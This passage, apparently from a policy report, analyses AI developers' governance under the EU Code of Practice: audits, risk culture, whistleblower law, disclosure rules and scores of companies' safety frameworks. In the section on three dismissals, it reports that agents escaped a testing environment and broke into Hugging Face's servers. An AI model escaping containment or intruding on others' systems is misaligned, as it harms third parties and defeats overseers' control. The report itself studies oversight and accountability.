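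Auditors may also arrive too late. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Larkfield's auditors discovered the untested versions only after customers had been using them for months. But a late audit can still improve the next release. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, so part of an audit's benefit comes before it starts. Larkfield could have auditors check every release beforehand, but they would then share responsibility for the decision to release and could hardly audit it impartially afterwards.

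Finally, giving more people access to a developer's secrets increases the risk of a leak. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, but this figure isn't specific to auditors, so it doesn't show how much risk they pose. Banks and cloud providers routinely let outsiders review their security, and such reviews also find weaknesses that the company can fix.

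Developers can reduce the danger by limiting what each auditor sees. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, examined the private reasoning of two OpenAI models under limits on time and the number of queries. For the most sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues suggest a secure environment from which auditors can't copy anything. Many audits don't need such material. Larkfield's auditors, for example, could compare fingerprints instead of opening the model files to establish that two models had changed after testing.

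## Risk culture and protection for staff who object

Larkfield's auditors took months to discover that engineers had loosened a filter after a model's final test. If one of the engineers had told the head of internal audit right away, the company could have retested the model within days.

The members of any formal oversight body see only what they ask for or what others send them. The European Commission likewise says in *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that regulators might never detect some violations without insiders. A company can give staff more people to turn to, such as an ethics board, but an engineer who reports her own team risks a lot and usually gains nothing. She needs reason to expect that the company will listen and won't punish her.

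### Measure 8.3 and its seven examples

A company's risk culture is how its people habitually treat risk, for instance whether they mention a doubtful test result in a meeting or keep quiet. Measure 8.3 sets a general duty to ensure a balanced approach to systemic risk. Below it, Samwald and colleagues list seven indicators of a healthy culture. These are examples, not duties, and a signatory that meets all seven could still have a poor culture.

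| Example | What an outsider can check | What only the company can show |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the Framework to staff | Executives' public statements | Internal messages and meetings |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions on systemic risk | Almost nothing | Written objections and the replies to them |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Little, apart from top executives' pay at listed companies | Contracts and bonus rules |
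| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to, and understand the Framework | Results, if the company publishes them | Questions, response rates and results by team |
| Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Almost nothing | The number of reports and what happened after each |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find | Whether the policy is on the website | Whether staff received it |
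| The company does not retaliate against people who inform competent authorities about systemic risks | Dismissals and lawsuits that become public | The reasons for them, and quieter penalties such as bad evaluations |

Outsiders can fully check only whether the policy is on the company's website. This is the least informative item in the table, since a company can publish an excellent policy and ignore it. The AI Office can check more because it can request the items in the right-hand column.

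Even the company's own figures need interpreting. Suppose Larkfield's reporting channel received 40 reports last year and a competitor's received none. The Code treats active use of the channel as a healthy sign, which seems right, because it is hard to believe that nobody at a large AI developer saw a problem all year. But a jump from 40 to 120 could mean that staff trust the channel more or that the company is getting worse. The number of reports that led to a change would be more useful.

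Staff surveys miss people who resigned in protest. Larkfield's results could improve because its harshest critics have left, so it should survey departing staff as well.

### What EU law protects

The Code leaves the main protection to Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower law, which member states implement through national legislation. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. This protection applies from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

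The directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. They must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. An employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish them for reporting. An employer that takes action against someone who has reported a breach has to prove it had another reason. This helps the person who reported, because the employer holds most of the evidence. Companies with at least 50 workers must also have an internal reporting channel, and normally have three months to tell the person what they have done about the report.

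The directive protects only reports of breaches. A Larkfield engineer who reports that the company skipped tests required by its Framework has a good claim to protection, because she could reasonably believe that skipping them infringes Article 55. A colleague who reports that Larkfield should stop training larger models has a much weaker claim, because no law prohibits training them.

Staff of several AI companies complained about this limit in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, attached the letter to his US Senate testimony. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Article 55 has narrowed this gap in the EU by making it illegal to leave systemic risks unassessed or unmitigated.

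The directive probably doesn't protect staff outside the EU. Its list of protected people does not mention where they work, but member states apply it through their own laws and courts, and under EU rules an employee's protection against dismissal generally depends on the law of the country where she usually works. A Larkfield engineer in Dublin is clearly covered, but one in San Francisco would probably have to persuade a Californian court to apply Irish law, which is unlikely to succeed. This is a large gap because many of the people who build the most capable models work in the United States.

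The Code's example on retaliation is broader than the directive because it covers "any person", wherever they work, and information about systemic risks even if nobody has broken a law. But it mentions only information provided to competent authorities, whereas the directive also protects internal reports. The example also gives a dismissed engineer no right to compensation or to her old job, so she would have to rely on the AI Office to act.

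### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Commission launched a reporting tool for insiders at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among its intended users. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets them track their reports and answer the AI Office's questions without revealing who they are. The AI Office has documented internal procedures for protecting their identities. Complaints about AI systems go through a separate tool.

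Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out that users had no legal protection from retaliation under the Act during the tool's first eight months. Staff outside the EU may still have none. The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, which seems to include an engineer in San Francisco, but anonymity may be her only protection.

Staff who report a problem anonymously are easier to identify when few people know about it. If only four engineers knew about the loosened filter and the AI Office asked Larkfield about that filter, Larkfield could guess who had reported it. The AI Office could make guessing harder by requesting the release logs for every model and finding the discrepancy itself.

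### Whom to tell

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main drawback | Protection under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Can fix the problem the same day | May have caused it | Yes, most clearly if the employee uses the official channel |
| Board | Can overrule the executives | Meets rarely and may trust the executives more | Yes, if the official channel leads there |
| AI Office | Can demand documents and order changes | May take months | Yes, even if the employee did not tell the company first |
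| Outside evaluator | Understands the technical problem | Can't force the company to do anything | Generally no |
| Press | Can put pressure on the company quickly | May publish details that help attackers | Only under certain conditions |

The directive protects someone who goes public if she has already reported to the authorities and they did not act in time. It also protects her if she goes public immediately because she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or achieve little.

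California draws a similar line. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who explains that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who inform the government or people within their company, but not those who inform private third parties or the press.

Some warnings don't require revealing confidential information. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify before the city council at its speaker's request. He could give his warning as an opinion, but an engineer who wants to prove that her company released an untested model has to reveal something confidential, so it matters whom she tells.

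### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation and that Balesni had also worked on it.

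OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it could no longer trust them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. In BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), it added that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed. It has not published the details.

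The researchers gave their account in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, and in posts on social media:

- Korbak reported that the company told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and the letter maintains that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during the investigation.
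- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that humans can monitor it. He maintains that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, checked with his managers and believed that senior staff supported the work.
- Wang reported that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

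Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly because their work had become inconvenient. The best evidence would be the written policy at the time, the investigators' findings, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff with no role in safety. None of this is public, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the accounts.

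The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements are mildly reassuring about OpenAI's attitude to outside scrutiny but reveal little about why it dismissed the three researchers.

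### The dismissals under Measure 8.3

If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals are compatible with Measure 8.3. The measure doesn't protect staff who mishandle secrets, and Article 55 requires providers to keep their models secure. The company's handling of the dismissals could still damage its risk culture, because staff who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may stop talking to evaluators even where this is allowed. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining the rule to staff without describing the incident.

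Even if the researchers are right, the example on retaliation doesn't clearly apply, because METR is a private organisation, not a competent authority. The example's reference to a person "publishing or providing" information might cover public disclosures, but Korbak's and Balesni's contacts with outside groups were not publications. Korbak would have had a much better case if he had sent the same material to the AI Office. The wording therefore gives staff a reason to go to a regulator rather than an evaluator, even when the evaluator is already investigating the incident and understands it better.

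The AI Office would have to rely on other parts of the measure. Dismissing people for raising risks, or for doing assigned work with an outside investigator, is hard to reconcile with letting staff challenge decisions and giving risk staff sufficient independence. The remaining risk staff would also learn to be cautious about what they report, which is the opposite of a balanced approach to risk. The AI Office would have a reasonable argument under the measure's general duty, but not an easy one, because OpenAI could point to other examples in the measure that it meets.

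### A policy that respects secrets and objections

AI developers have good reasons for confidentiality. A leaked description of a model's safeguards can help criminals get around them, and a leaked research method can help a less careful competitor. But a company can also use confidentiality to hide skipped tests, and it usually decides for itself what counts as confidential.

The law resolves much of this conflict when the disclosure goes to a regulator. Under the directive, a person who reports a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The AI Office must protect the confidential information it receives.

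Disclosures to outside evaluators are harder to protect. Bullock doubts that the law should protect them, and a general right to share secrets with any safety group does seem too broad, since any organisation can call itself a safety group. Korbak and colleagues reply, in effect, that safety staff can't do their jobs without close contact with outside experts. A company can address both concerns by naming the evaluators in advance. The directive also allows a third party to operate a company's internal reporting channel. If Larkfield appointed an evaluator to do this, a report to the evaluator would count as an internal report, and the directive would protect it.

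Published company policies cover parts of the problem. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy gives staff an anonymous hotline and prohibits retaliation. In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, American senators had asked whether OpenAI itself followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised that non-disparagement clauses, which forbid former staff to criticise a company, would not stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. That promise protects criticism, but not necessarily the disclosure of a confidential test result that would support it. In October 2026, Korbak and colleagues were still asking OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

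A fuller policy for Larkfield could contain the following rules:

- Staff may give the AI Office any information relevant to a suspected breach, and no contract with Larkfield restricts this.
- Reports about executives go directly to the chair of the risk committee.
- A list names the approved evaluators and what staff may share with each. For anything else, staff ask the chief risk officer, who must answer within two working days and give reasons for a refusal.
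- Some material, such as model weights and working methods for bypassing safeguards, leaves the company only through a secure procedure.
- An employee who makes an honest mistake with confidential information and reports it promptly does not lose her job for it.
- Before Larkfield dismisses anyone who works on systemic risk, a director outside management reviews the written reasons, and the employee can respond to them.

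The last rule would slow dismissals, which is a problem if someone is leaking secrets. Larkfield could suspend that person's access immediately and hold the review afterwards.

Going to the press is the most difficult case. The 2024 open letter asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Larkfield could accept this and still forbid staff to publish details that would help an attacker. An engineer ignored by both the company and the AI Office could then tell a journalist that Larkfield had released a model with an untested filter, but not how to get past the filter.

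## What a company must disclose about its governance

Larkfield's engineer would have less reason to call a journalist if outsiders could already see how the company decides on releases. A company can disclose its structure (who holds which responsibility), its decisions (what somebody approved, and when), and its reasons (the evidence and objections behind each decision). It can also disclose one of these and hide the others. Larkfield could publish its whole table of responsibilities without revealing that it had released a model with an untested filter.

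How a disclosure can be used also depends on who receives it. The AI Office can demand documents and order changes. The public, including researchers, journalists and companies that build on the model, can compare developers but has to take most facts on trust. The company's staff have little formal power, but they can check a document against what they saw happen.

### What the Code requires

Samwald and colleagues spread the disclosure duties over several commitments.

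| Measure | What the signatory discloses | Who receives it, and when | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | How it allocates responsibility for systemic risk, and how it confirms updates to the Framework | AI Office, as part of the Framework | Structure |
| 1.3 | A changelog with a version number, the date, and how and why the Framework changed | AI Office, with each update | Reasons for changing the rules |
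| 1.4 | The whole Framework, unredacted | AI Office, within five business days of confirmation | Structure, and the criteria for decisions |
| 7.2 and 7.7 | A Model Report on how it decided to proceed and why the risks are acceptable | AI Office, normally by the release date | Decision and reasons |
| 10.1 | Its processes, measures and key decisions, and why it chose particular methods | AI Office, on request | Decision and reasons |
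| 10.2 | Summaries of the Framework and Model Reports | Public, "if and insofar as necessary" | Depends on the summary |

Nearly all required governance disclosures go to the AI Office. The Office may let a signatory acting in good faith deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days late, but the signatory must still explain its decision to proceed in an interim report.

The Code doesn't explicitly require the Model Report to name the people involved in the decision or record who disagreed. Larkfield could write that its chief executive had considered the risk officer's opinion and leave out that the opinion was negative. The AI Office could request the opinion under Measure 10.1, but it might not know that it had reason to. The Code also requires companies to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, but it is unclear whether this period covers records of key decisions.

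The Code does not give staff a right to see any of these documents. The closest provision is one of its examples of a healthy risk culture, in which leaders explain the Framework to employees. A Larkfield tester may therefore never read the Model Report that relies on her tests.

### "If and insofar as necessary"

A signatory has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. This condition determines both whether it has to publish anything and how much.

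Measure 10.2 is probably best read as requiring a company to publish what people outside it need in order to do their part in reducing risk. A hospital that builds a product on Larkfield's model, for example, needs to know which safeguards come with the model and which it has to add. A narrower reading is that publication is hardly ever necessary, because the AI Office already has the full documents. This would leave the measure with almost no effect, and it fits badly with the chapter's rule of interpretation, which favours whatever helps to reduce risk. A broader reading is that publication is always necessary, because an outside researcher might spot a mistake, but this shows only that publication is useful, and the drafters chose the stronger word "necessary".

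This reading works well for safeguards but less well for governance. The hospital doesn't need to know who chairs Larkfield's risk committee. Researchers need such facts to judge whether to trust Larkfield's risk assessments, but this reduces risk more indirectly. A company that wants to publish as little as possible will therefore find governance the easiest thing to omit. Similarly, the minimum content of a published Model Report summary includes the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but not who approved the release.

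Companies may also remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that meets the Code's criteria. If all of a company's models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its Framework either.

This condition is hard to enforce from outside, as Mistral's case shows. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, recommended that the company publish a full safety framework and its governance structure. Mistral has signed the Code, but the recommendation doesn't show a breach, since outsiders can't tell whether Mistral has a systemic-risk model or relies on an exemption. Mistral replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises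 open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it is a poor reason to publish less, because users who add their own controls need even more to know what the developer tested.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no such condition. Large developers of the most capable models must publish a framework that covers, among other topics, the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows its own processes. If a developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security details.

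California is therefore stricter than the Code about what the public sees, but the state, unlike the AI Office, does not routinely receive an unredacted copy. California's law also covers a narrower set of risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI (2025) quotes in its December framework, requires a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model that slowly undermined elections could present a systemic risk in the EU without meeting that definition.

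New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The AI Act allows much larger fines, of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

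A company subject to both EU and Californian rules will often write one document for both. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, also serves as its published framework for California. Some of what Europeans can read about American developers may therefore be public because of Californian law.

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI similarly keeps its Preparedness Framework separate. This separation makes it easier to see what a company considers legally binding. It also lets a company keep its most ambitious promises out of the document regulators are most likely to enforce.

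### What xAI changed

Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's February 2025 framework with its August *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025). In February, xAI committed to letting external teams test its safeguards. In August, it replaced this commitment with a statement that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats, but in August it said only that it "may" do so. It published neither a changelog nor its reasons for the changes.

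The December version, which xAI wrote for SB 53, still had numerical limits. To be deployed, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit is very lax, but stating it as a number let anyone see that. xAI also promised that employees could report departures from the framework anonymously and without retaliation.

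In its June 2026 version, xAI (2026) adopted much of the Code's vocabulary. It removed both numerical limits, the names of the tests and the passage on anonymous reports by employees. Some of the new text is firmer. xAI now undertakes to conduct a full risk assessment at least once a year and to proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. In December it had left open the possibility that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a test identified. But without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell what xAI would find unacceptable.

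xAI's section on governance is two sentences long. It says that xAI has internal structures designed to meet applicable laws and conducts legal and compliance reviews. xAI mentions "risk owners" elsewhere but doesn't identify them by title, so a reader can't tell whether anyone outside research and products monitors the risks. Other passages, including a list of possible sources of information that runs from web searches to expert interviews, follow the Code almost word for word, so a reader learns little about xAI from them.

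The AI Office may have a fuller version of xAI's June document, with the risk tiers, job titles and changelog that the Code requires. The Code does not clearly require companies to publish the changelog. California does require them to publish justifications for changes. The June document contains no justification for dropping the limits, though xAI could have published one separately.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three councils that could review the company's plans, but version 3.0 refers only to the "appropriate governance function", as Stelling and colleagues point out. Without the names, outsiders cannot ask whether the right council met. A company that often reorganises has some reason to avoid names that will soon be out of date, but it could record the changes in a changelog.

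### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause regardless of competitors was a larger reversal than xAI's, but Anthropic explained it. In a post published with version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, the company argued that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

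The post adds that governments had acted slowly and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. The policy itself also argues that if one careful developer pauses and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. An executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Because Anthropic published its reasons, people can examine them. Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to improve the tests but a weak reason to drop the pledge to pause, since Anthropic was already applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. The argument from competition is stronger, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it first adopted the policy. Anthropic answers that it had hoped other companies and governments would join it by the time the hardest safeguards were needed.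 Their failure to do so is a real change in circumstances, but a pledge that depended on their joining was less firm than many readers had thought. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version found, took effect in July and keeps some narrower commitments to delay. One applies if Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Another applies if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match. Both depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors' unreleased work, so outsiders will rarely know whether either one requires a delay.

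Version 3.4 also narrowed Anthropic's promise to share unredacted Risk Reports with staff. The promise had covered all staff with regular clearance. It now covers at least 200 employees, and the others get minimally redacted copies. According to the changelog, Anthropic made the change because some information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The same update requires Anthropic to disclose publicly, in general terms, when it redacts a Risk Report.

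Anthropic keeps earlier versions of the policy on a public page, with marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller updates. As of May 2026, the page had no comparison for the complete rewrite, where the changes mattered most, although one might have been hard to read.

### From transparency to accountability

The usual argument for disclosure is that it makes companies accountable. This only works if someone reads what the company discloses, compares it with something, and can act on the result.

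Stelling and colleagues compared the versions from before and after xAI's 2025 changes and found that the wording had become weaker, but they could only publish their findings. Anthropic's readers pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0, and the company clarified both in version 3.1 less than six weeks later. By version 3.4, however, it had not restored the pause pledge it had dropped, despite criticism and a recommendation from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers to do so. Publicity seems to be enough to secure a correction when the company gives up very little by making it.

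The public can compare a company's framework with an earlier version or a competitor's, but not with what the company actually did. Larkfield could publish its release procedure in full, and readers still would not discover that two models had changed after their final tests. The AI Office could discover it by requesting the test records and release logs. An employee who had the Model Report might notice it the same day, because the report would describe a filter setting that her team had just changed. Anthropic relies on staff in a similar way, since employees with the unredacted Risk Report can object if the public version hides too much. Scrutiny by employees is a good reason for companies to show their staff more than the Code requires, and it weakens when fewer employees see everything.

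The AI Office can act on what a company discloses, but it may still overlook decisions that look like technical details. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success at the task, assuming the model could have done it. This choice is cautious because it risks overestimating the danger rather than missing it. But OpenAI presented it as part of the method, and nothing required the company to identify it as a choice.

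Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers must make such judgements, so that each company would state what it chose and on what principle. The AI Office could then see, for example, that four companies count refusals one way and a fifth another. The list would not settle which way is right, and companies could fill it in with standard phrases. It would still make comparison much easier than it is now, when each company decides which choices to mention.

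### Vaguer promises

Disclosure may also make companies' promises vaguer. If a company can be fined or embarrassed for breaking a precise promise, its lawyers will advise it to fill its framework with terms like "may" and "as appropriate", because such a framework is almost impossible to violate.

Some evidence supports this. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its next policy extended the interval to six months, and Anthropic said one lesson was that its policies needed more flexibility. Its stated reason, that the short deadline led to rushed tests, is plausible, but a company with no deadline would have had no missed deadline to disclose. xAI also dropped its numerical limits as legal duties arrived, but it first weakened its wording to "may" before SB 53 was in force, so fines can't be the whole explanation.

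Outsiders noticed these changes only because the earlier promises were precise and public. This helps only once, because nobody can catch a company weakening a promise that was vague from the start.

Requiring minimum content is a better way to prevent vague disclosures. A signatory can't satisfy Measure 1.1 just by stating that its governance is appropriate, because the Framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility and justify its criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can object to a vague description even if the company has followed it. California's list of required topics also partly limits vagueness, but a law that mainly punishes companies for breaking their own commitments gives them a strong reason to make weak commitments.

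Regulators can also make precise commitments less risky by treating a lapse that a company reports and corrects more leniently than a promise too vague to break. They should accept admissions of ignorance as well. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, describes the company's approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it. The AI Office may want to know when OpenAI will fill this gap, but an admitted gap is easier to question than a threshold that nobody can measure.

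## How oversight functions are assessed

A Framework can describe a chief risk officer in admirable detail while the chief executive ignores everything she writes. An assessor who wants to know whether an oversight function is any good can ask four questions about it, which need different kinds of evidence:

- Does the function exist? Published policies, organisation charts and job titles usually settle this.
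- Is it well designed? The assessor compares its powers and reporting lines with a standard, such as bank law or the Code. Detailed documents are enough for this too.
- Does it operate as designed? Answering this takes minutes, dated opinions, system logs and interviews, so it is mostly a job for auditors and regulators. A drill can also help. Larkfield could give its testers an invented, alarming result and count the days until the risk committee hears of it.
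- Does it change outcomes? The assessor has to find decisions that would have gone differently without it.

Evidence on outcomes is the hardest to get. Researchers who studied the effect of risk officers on banks had dozens of banks to compare and still disagreed. If only 5 to 15 companies have models with systemic risk, as the Code's chairs assumed, statistical comparison won't help much. An assessor can instead trace individual decisions, for instance by comparing the release plan before and after the risk officer gave her opinion. This method misses cases in which the head of research fixed a problem early because he expected her to object.

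A good answer to one question about an oversight function is weak evidence of a good answer to the next. A bad answer is a more reliable sign that the next will also be bad, because a function that doesn't exist can't operate, although someone may be doing the work without the title.

### Twelve policies and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, provide the most detailed evidence on which oversight functions companies' written policies include. They compared the catastrophic risk policies of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The study excludes Mistral, which had made the same promise but had not published a policy.

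The 65 criteria come from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues, which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Each criterion has a checklist and a possible score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that a company "may" do something. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

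The companies scored between 7% (Cohere) and 49% (Anthropic) on governance, with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 75% on governance, the highest of the four groups, but only 39% on risk analysis. They suggest that companies have yet to adopt governance practices that already exist, since banks and airlines worked out long ago how to set up a risk committee or an audit function, whereas nobody yet knows how to do some of the risk analysis.

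This seems right to me as far as the existence of the practices goes, but the 75% is a little flattering.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that led in capabilities at the time. A company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise.

Six of the criteria match the Code's four responsibilities fairly closely.

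| Responsibility in the Code | Closest criterion | Highest scores | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver 90%, Anthropic 25% | Nine at 10% or less |
| Ownership | Named risk owners | Microsoft 75%, Anthropic and NVIDIA 50% | Nine at 25% or less |
| Support and monitoring | Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | Eight at 0% |
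| Support and monitoring | Ability to challenge management | G42, NVIDIA and OpenAI 50%; Anthropic and Meta 25% | Seven at 10% or less |
| Assurance | Internal audit | Microsoft 50%, Anthropic and G42 25% | Two at 10%, seven at 0% |
| Assurance | External audit | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% | Cohere at 25%; Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI at 10% |

The companies promised more external audit than internal audit, which is the reverse of the Code's priority.

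Companies can receive the same score for very different practices. On the ability to challenge management, OpenAI scored 50% for its Safety Advisory Group, although leadership can decide without the group. NVIDIA also scored 50%, for interviewing its engineers about capabilities and threats, which is a good way to gather information but not obviously a way to challenge management. The table is more reliable for finding companies that wrote nothing than for ranking the others.

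SaferAI also has a stake in the results. Three of the study's authors helped write the framework behind the criteria, and SaferAI contributed to G42's policy, which came second on governance with 38%. The study discloses both facts and publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42's scores are too generous.

### How a sentence becomes a score

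Stelling and colleagues, for example, gave Microsoft's policy 50% on the internal audit criterion, the score for policies that address a criterion moderately well but with important gaps. The policy states that it is "subject to Microsoft's broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit". This statement is firm and describes the audit function as independent, but it leaves open whether the auditors examine AI risks and the controls against them, or only whether staff followed the procedure.

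G42 promised "independent internal audits to verify compliance with our policy". The commitment is firm but limits the audits to compliance, so it scored 25%. xAI promised to review its adherence to its policy regularly but did not mention independence, so it scored 10%. OpenAI's policy did not mention internal audit and scored zero.

Microsoft scored higher than G42 even though its sentence is vague about what the auditors cover, and G42 lost points for being specific. One could defend the opposite order, because a reader at least knows what G42 has promised.

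Suppose Larkfield wrote that its head of internal audit tests every year whether the controls against systemic risk work, and reports the results to the risk committee. Larkfield would probably score 75% or more as soon as it published this, even if it had not yet hired an auditor.

### Documents and practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although its policy committed it to sharing evaluation results. The study also scores companies on whether they have a process, without assessing its quality. For example, a company could score well on external audit and then hire auditors who know nothing about AI.

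The study can also understate a company's oversight because it counts only the safety policies themselves. Microsoft scored 10% or less on board oversight, even though it had assigned oversight of responsible AI to a board committee in a separate report. A score of zero is therefore decent evidence that a company has not made a commitment in its policy, but weak evidence that the function doesn't exist.

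Some scores are also out of date. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee.

The scores also don't measure whether companies comply with the Code. For instance, the study assessed Anthropic's voluntary policy, not the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for regulators. Seven of the twelve companies have signed the Safety and Security chapter or the whole Code. Their median governance score is 21%, compared with 18% for the other five. With so few companies, this difference means very little, but it doesn't suggest that the signatories started out with much better documented governance.

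### Seven reviewers and 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, looks at a wider range of evidence in its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected model cards, research papers, benchmark results and news up to 3 June, and sent the companies a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai responded.

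Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain. They could weight the indicators as they liked. The index publishes only the average of their grades, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all seven thought the company was mediocre or that they disagreed sharply.

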